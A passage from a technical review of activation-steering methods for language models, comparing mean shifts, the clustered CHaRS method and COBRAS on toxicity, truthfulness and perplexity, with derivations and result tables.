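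Suppose the source set has a cluster centred at (0,0) with three quarters of the points and another at (4,0) with the rest. The target set has clusters centred at (0,2) and (4,6), in the same proportions. The source mean is (1,0) and the target mean is (1,3), so the mean shift is (0,3). This moves the larger cluster to (0,3), one unit past its target cluster, and the smaller one to (4,3), three units short. Such an edit would be too strong for some kinds of input and too weak for others.

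A single shift is enough for several clusters if they all need the same one. To test whether they do, a researcher can cluster both sets, fit a shift to each matched pair of clusters, and check on held-out examples whether the shifts differ by more than noise. Finding clusters doesn't show that the data has distinct groups, because *k*-means, the usual clustering method, returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for.

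A full matrix is more flexible than a vector. In $d$ dimensions, an affine map can send up to $d+1$ centres in general position to any chosen targets, so in principle one map could move the centres of 32 clusters in 2,304 dimensions to their targets. But covariance matching uses only the overall means and covariances, so it generally won't find that map.

Two clouds can also differ in ways that neither statistic captures. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the two sets had different shapes but the same mean and variance, so covariance matching would leave every activation unchanged. To look for such a difference, a researcher can edit held-out source activations, then train a linear classifier and a small neural network to distinguish them from target activations. If only the network succeeds on new data, the edit has left a difference in shape. This is a warning sign, but the edit may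 still work because the frozen layers above may not use that difference.

If later layers read the concept linearly, doubling the strength doubles the change in the output scores. Otherwise the effect can level off, reverse, or depend on where the activation started. The seven-strength curve that Tan and colleagues used tests this directly, provided it is plotted for individual inputs. If half of the inputs have a slope of 2 and half have a slope of −1, their average is still a straight line, with a slope of 0.5. Nonlinear reading may explain the gap between linear and nonlinear spectral editing on BBQ, but we can't tell without the missing controls.

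Failing one of these tests doesn't show that several maps would do better. In his thesis, Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple for behaviours that a model represents nonlinearly. Tan and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation, along with datasets that were too small or poor, or a single label that covered several separate behaviours. Only the last explanation is clearly a reason to split the data into clusters. If the examples are just noisy, splitting them makes each estimate worse.

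Braun also found that a standard linear classifier separated the two sets with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that steered badly. This is little evidence of how the model represents those behaviours, because he measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations he had used for fitting. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate 1,000 points however they are labelled.

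### CHaRS: a shift for each cluster

CHaRS (concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering), the clustered method of Abdullaev and colleagues, replaces the single shift with a mixture of several shifts. Its theory treats each set as a mixture of Gaussian clouds, so every pair of clouds would have its own covariance-matching map. Estimating that many covariances is unreliable, so CHaRS assumes that paired clouds have equal covariances, which reduces each map to a shift. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving every cluster its own variance for each coordinate, but this brought no improvement.

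1. Cluster the source activations with *k*-means into $k$ clusters with centres $a_i$, each containing a share $p_i$ of the points. Do the same for the target set, with centres $b_j$ and shares $q_j$.
2. Pair the clusters by optimal transport. The plan is a table of non-negative numbers $\pi_{ij}$, the share of all points that goes from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$. Row $i$ must add up to $p_i$ and column $j$ to $q_j$. Among all such tables, choose the one that minimises
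$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\pi_{ij}.$$
A small $\varepsilon$ gives a sharp pairing, which sends each cluster to one or a few nearby ones. A large $\varepsilon$ gives a blurred pairing, which spreads each cluster over all the targets.
3. Compute a shift for each source cluster, from its centre to the average of the target centres it goes to:
$$D_i = \frac1{p_i}\sum_j\pi_{ij}\,b_j - a_i .$$
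4. During generation, move each activation $h$ by a weighted mixture of these shifts, $h\mapsto h+\alpha\sum_i w_i(h)D_i$. In the released code, the weights are
$$w_i(h) \propto p_i\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert h-a_i\rVert^2}{\sigma\,m(h)}\Big),$$
scaled to add up to 1, where $m(h)$ is the median squared distance from $h$ to the source centres. A smaller bandwidth $\sigma$ concentrates the weight on the nearest clusters.

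Clustering and pairing are iterative, but neither uses gradients to train a model. Because the weights depend on $h$, the edit can't be merged into the model.

In the two-cluster example, a sharp pairing sends (0,0) to (0,2) and (4,0) to (4,6), so the shifts are (0,2) and (0,6). A fully blurred pairing sends both clusters to the target mean (1,3), so the shifts are (1,3) and (−3,3). An activation with cluster weights 0.2 and 0.8 moves by (0,5.2) under the sharp pairing and by (−2.2,3) under the blurred one. The blurred pairing adds a large sideways movement unrelated to the difference between the sets.

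For toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues applied CHaRS at every layer, fitting the layers one after another, as Linear-AcT does. Each model continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Edit | Flagged by classifier (%) | Flagged by judge model (%) | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, own output | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 2.93 | 10.8 | 14.40 | 6.24 | 53.0 |
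| | Linear-AcT | 0.67 | 4.6 | 14.62 | 6.27 | 51.8 |
| | CHaRS | 0.53 | 3.6 | 15.06 | 6.25 | 50.7 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 4.80 | 14.6 | 9.17 | 5.86 | 65.5 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.93 | 7.7 | 9.32 | 5.62 | 64.6 |
| | CHaRS | 1.23 | 4.8 | 9.85 | 5.68 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.43 | 10.3 | 10.13 | 6.64 | 74.3 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.80 | 6.1 | 10.36 | 6.54 | 73.7 |
| | CHaRS | 1.03 | 5.0 | 10.61 | 6.42 | 73.4 |

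CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on all three models, though on Gemma2-2B the difference is about one continuation in 1,000. Abdullaev and colleagues write that CHaRS doesn't reduce general ability relative to Linear-AcT. This holds for the perplexity of the models' own output, but CHaRS raised Wikipedia perplexity two to four and a half times as much as Linear-AcT did, and MMLU accuracy was slightly lower with CHaRS on every model. A somewhat stronger Linear-AcT edit would also produce this pattern.

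The comparison also leaves out the mean shift. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the mean shift reduced toxicity about as well as Linear-AcT, so a clustered version has to beat the unclustered one.

### The cluster shifts average to the mean shift

Makarov proved a short identity that explains when the two can differ. If each centre is the mean of its cluster, then for any pairing whose rows and columns have the right totals,

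$$\sum_i p_i D_i = \mu_t-\mu_s .$$

1. Multiplying the definition of $D_i$ by $p_i$ gives $p_iD_i = \sum_j\pi_{ij}b_j - p_ia_i$.
2. Add this up over all source clusters. Each target centre $b_j$ then has the total weight $\sum_i\pi_{ij}$, which is $q_j$ because column $j$ adds up to $q_j$. The sum is therefore $\sum_jq_jb_j-\sum_ip_ia_i$.
3. Averaging the cluster means by cluster size gives the mean of the whole set. The first sum is therefore $\mu_t$ and the second is $\mu_s$.

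In the example, the sharp pairing gives $0.75\,(0,2)+0.25\,(0,6)=(0,3)$, and the blurred pairing gives $0.75\,(1,3)+0.25\,(-3,3)=(0,3)$. Both equal the mean shift.

Subtracting the identity from the edit at strength 1 shows how far an activation's movement departs from the mean shift:

$$\sum_i w_i(h)D_i-(\mu_t-\mu_s)=\sum_i\big(w_i(h)-p_i\big)D_i .$$

A clustered map moves an activation by exactly the mean shift when the activation's weights equal the cluster sizes, no matter how the clusters are paired. The map can differ from the mean shift only for activations whose weights differ from those sizes.

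With the settings in the released toxicity code, the edit is almost the same as the mean shift. The code uses four clusters of text averages and a bandwidth of 1. The four centres lie close together and far from any single token, so each token is nearly the same distance from all of them. For a typical token, the exponential factor in $w_i(h)$ was at most 1.29 times as large for one cluster as for another. At a single layer, the average movement differed from the mean shift by 0.7 to 2.7% of its length. The cause is again that the method is fitted on whole texts but edits individual tokens.

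### Eight tests of equivalence

Makarov then tested how this affects generated text, on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The first experiment used the CHaRS paper's own code at every layer, at strengths 0.5 and 1, to compare CHaRS with Mean-AcT, the mean shift fitted layer by layer. Before the run, Makarov decided to count the methods as equivalent if they differed by no more than 10% in toxicity and 2% in perplexity.

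All eight tests (two models, two strengths, two measures) showed equivalence. The largest difference was 3.1% in toxicity and 0.3% in perplexity. Equivalence is a stronger result than a failure to find a difference, because each 90% interval lay entirely within its margin. The margins weren't publicly registered, and Makarov fitted each method only once. Makarov also saw no advantage over Linear-AcT, but did not test Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where Abdullaev and colleagues reported the largest gains.

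### Maps that do depart from the mean shift

The identity also suggests how to build a clustered map that behaves differently. Makarov fitted one on individual tokens, with 32 clusters, a sharp pairing and a bandwidth of 0.1. This bandwidth concentrates the weights on nearby clusters. Each model continued 3,000 toxic prompts with the edit applied at one middle layer, and toxic-bert, a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments, scored the continuations. The table gives the change in average toxicity relative to a mean shift of the same strength and pooling.

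| Map | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS settings, 4 clusters | +5% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Token-level, 4 clusters | −16% | −31% | −1% | −18% |
| Token-level, 32 clusters | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Nearly constant map | −22% | −30% | −14% | −29% |

Over three random starts of the clustering, the 32-cluster map left 37 to 39% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma at strength 3, and 51 to 61% less on Granite. The mean shift had already removed 85% of the original toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite, so the absolute gain is small. Continuations scoring at least 0.5 fell from 50 to 26 out of 3,000 on Gemma, and from 128 to 30 on Granite. At strength 1, the maps didn't differ significantly.

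At equal strength, the 32-cluster map produced somewhat less fluent text than the mean shift. Makarov therefore also compared it with a mean shift strong enough to reach the same toxicity, which took a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite. At matched toxicity, the clustered map's perplexity was 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite. Strong steering reduces fluency with either map, however. On prompts that weren't toxic, strength 3 raised perplexity by 23 to 37%.

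The nearly constant map makes these results harder to interpret. It uses the same 32 clusters and the same pairing, but with a wide bandwidth and no weighting by cluster size, so it moves every token by roughly the plain average of the 32 shifts. In the two-cluster example with the sharp pairing, that average is (0,4) instead of (0,3). Although this map applies nearly the same vector to every input, it left 14 to 30% less toxicity than the mean shift at strengths 2 and 3.

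Some of the gain from clustering may therefore come from finding a better or longer single vector rather than from treating tokens differently. On Gemma, the 32-cluster map and the nearly constant map did not clearly differ in toxicity. On Granite, the 32-cluster map was clearly better, but the two maps differ in both bandwidth and size weighting, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of adapting to each token.

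The 32-cluster map also doesn't work by picking out toxic words. Along the direction of the mean shift, it moved words typical of toxic comments only 1 to 6% further than the mean shift did, and it moved function words and punctuation 11 to 17% less. Most of the largest clusters contained function words and other frequent words, which suggests that *k*-means sorted tokens more by their role in the sentence than by kind of toxicity. Profanity and slurs were concentrated in some of the clusters with the longest shifts.

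How the clusters are paired matters once the weights are concentrated. Changing only the pairing, to the blurred one from the CHaRS code, made the 32-cluster map produce repeated fragments such as "of the. the. of the." at strength 3. On Gemma, perplexity fell from 7.0 at strength 2 to 6.5 at strength 3 even though the text got worse. Sideways movement, as in the two-cluster example, is a likely cause, since tokens moved two to three times as far sideways as with the sharp pairing, but Makarov did not test this. Makarov also didn't try simpler ways to pair the clusters, such as matching each one to its nearest counterpart, so it is unknown whether optimal transport is necessary.

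### The classifiers disagree

The fitting texts and toxic-bert's training data both come from the Jigsaw comments, so a map could learn to remove only what toxic-bert detects. Makarov therefore rescored the continuations with two other classifiers, one trained on offensive tweets and one trained on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements that includes implicit hate speech. The table again compares the 32-cluster map with the mean shift.

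| Classifier | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Offensive tweets | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
| ToxiGen | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |

On Granite, all three classifiers confirm the advantage. On Gemma, the offensive-tweet classifier confirms it only at strength 3, and the ToxiGen differences aren't statistically significant. The measured gain for the same Gemma continuations ranges from 9% to 39%. Makarov suggests that the advantage may largely reflect differences in profanity and slurs. Without human ratings, it is hard to tell how much less hostile the text became.

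Makarov also did not use a separate set of test prompts, and chose the configurations partly from pilot runs on the same 3,000 prompts, although the gain appeared at other layers too.

### Compressed models

Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights in fewer bits. Quantisation could disturb more parts of a clustered map than of a single vector. Makarov tested an 8-bit format (INT8) and a 4-bit format (NF4). In both, the 32-cluster map at strength 3 still removed 88 to 92% of the unedited model's toxicity. It left 29 to 46% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 56 to 60% less on Granite.

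A map fitted on the original model also worked on the NF4 version without refitting. Reusing the map did not significantly increase toxicity compared with fitting a new one, and the 95% intervals limit any increase to 14% of the toxicity that remains after the mean shift. NF4 by itself raised the toxicity of the unedited Granite model by 12%, so a developer should measure toxicity again after compression.

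The identity helps explain why quantisation disturbs these maps so little. When clusters are weighted by size, the average movement stays close to the mean shift, so quantisation changes both by about the same amount. The unweighted average depends on where the cluster boundaries fall, and restarting *k*-means with another random seed changed it by 12 to 29% of its length, at least as much as NF4 changed the size-weighted maps.

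### COBRAS: a direction for each activation

Dalili and colleagues compute a direction for each activation from individual examples instead of clusters. They derive their method, COBRAS, from a Schrödinger bridge, the random process closest to plain diffusion that turns one distribution into another. COBRAS treats activations as points on a sphere because their lengths vary little within a layer.

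1. Before use, compute a transport plan between the individual source and target activations, much as CHaRS does between clusters.
2. For an activation to be edited, average the directions towards the target examples and subtract the average of the directions towards the source examples. Nearby examples, and those that the plan links to other nearby examples, get more weight.
3. Move the activation along the sphere in several small steps, recomputing the direction each time, and finally restore its original length.

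Two factors control how far an activation moves. The first is $1/(1+e^{2\kappa c})$, where $c$ is the cosine between the activation and the mean difference and $\kappa$ is a constant. With $\kappa=1$, this factor falls from 0.73 at $c=-0.5$ to 0.27 at $c=0.5$, so activations that already resemble the target set move less.

The second factor is a gate, calculated once per prompt, based on how close the prompt is to the fitting examples. A developer might set it to start weakening the edit when a prompt is farther from those examples than 90% of a set of reference prompts. The edit is then applied at half strength to a prompt that is farther away than 95% of them, and not at all to one that is farther away than all of them.

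The table compares COBRAS with two closed-form edits from the same experiments. It uses the same measures as the earlier comparison with covariance matching, and "win rate" is measured on UltraFeedback.

| Model | Edit | Win rate (%) | Truthful and informative (%) | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | Mean shift | 49.9 | 37.9 | 0.076 | 75.6 |
| | Linear-AcT | 50.8 | 40.0 | 0.240 | 16.1 |
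| | COBRAS | 52.8 | 40.3 | 0.138 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Mean shift | 53.7 | 63.2 | 0.167 | 18.9 |
| | Linear-AcT | 53.0 | 42.7 | 0.189 | 18.8 |
| | COBRAS | 57.1 | 66.4 | 0.096 | 20.6 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | Mean shift | 50.9 | 61.0 | 0.152 | 19.6 |
| | Linear-AcT | 52.5 | 51.0 | 0.199 | 18.5 |
| | COBRAS | 59.7 | 68.1 | 0.107 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean shift | 50.0 | 67.7 | 0.119 | 28.2 |
| | Linear-AcT | 50.4 | 67.0 | 0.181 | 22.6 |
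| | COBRAS | 51.9 | 69.7 | 0.114 | 23.8 |

COBRAS had a higher win rate and truthfulness score than the other methods, including covariance matching, on all four models. It also had the lowest toxicity on every model except Falcon-7B, where the mean shift made the text largely incoherent. Some of its leads, such as those in truthfulness on Falcon-7B and toxicity on Qwen2.5-7B, are within the spread between runs. But on Mistral-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B, toxicity was 43% and 30% lower than with the mean shift, with modest increases in perplexity. Dalili and colleagues also tuned the strength of the mean shift, so COBRAS probably didn't win only because its edits were stronger.

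Answers became more truthful but less informative. On Mistral-7B, the share of truthful answers rose from 41.7% to 85.2%, while the share of informative ones fell from 94.8% to 80.3%.

These results are the best evidence that an edit can gain from adapting to each activation, but COBRAS also differs from a mean shift in its geometry, its strength rule and its gate. In the main text, Dalili and colleagues ablate each of these three, and each removal makes something worse. Replacing the adaptive direction with the mean difference while keeping all three would show how much the direction contributes, but none of these ablations does that.

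COBRAS also has to compare every edited activation with the stored examples, which slowed generation by 32%. Using a quarter of the examples and only two steps cut the slowdown to 7% but lowered the truthfulness score by 1.8 points.

The gate is easier to assess, because Dalili and colleagues added a simpler version of it to other methods. This version weakens the edit when a prompt is far from the nearest source examples. On LLaMA3.1-8B, they fitted COBRAS, the mean shift and two other methods on TruthfulQA and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. With this gate, accuracy on both benchmarks stayed close to the unedited model's for all four methods, but their truthfulness scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. A single vector with a gate can therefore protect performance on unrelated tasks about as well as a method that uses a separate direction for each activation.
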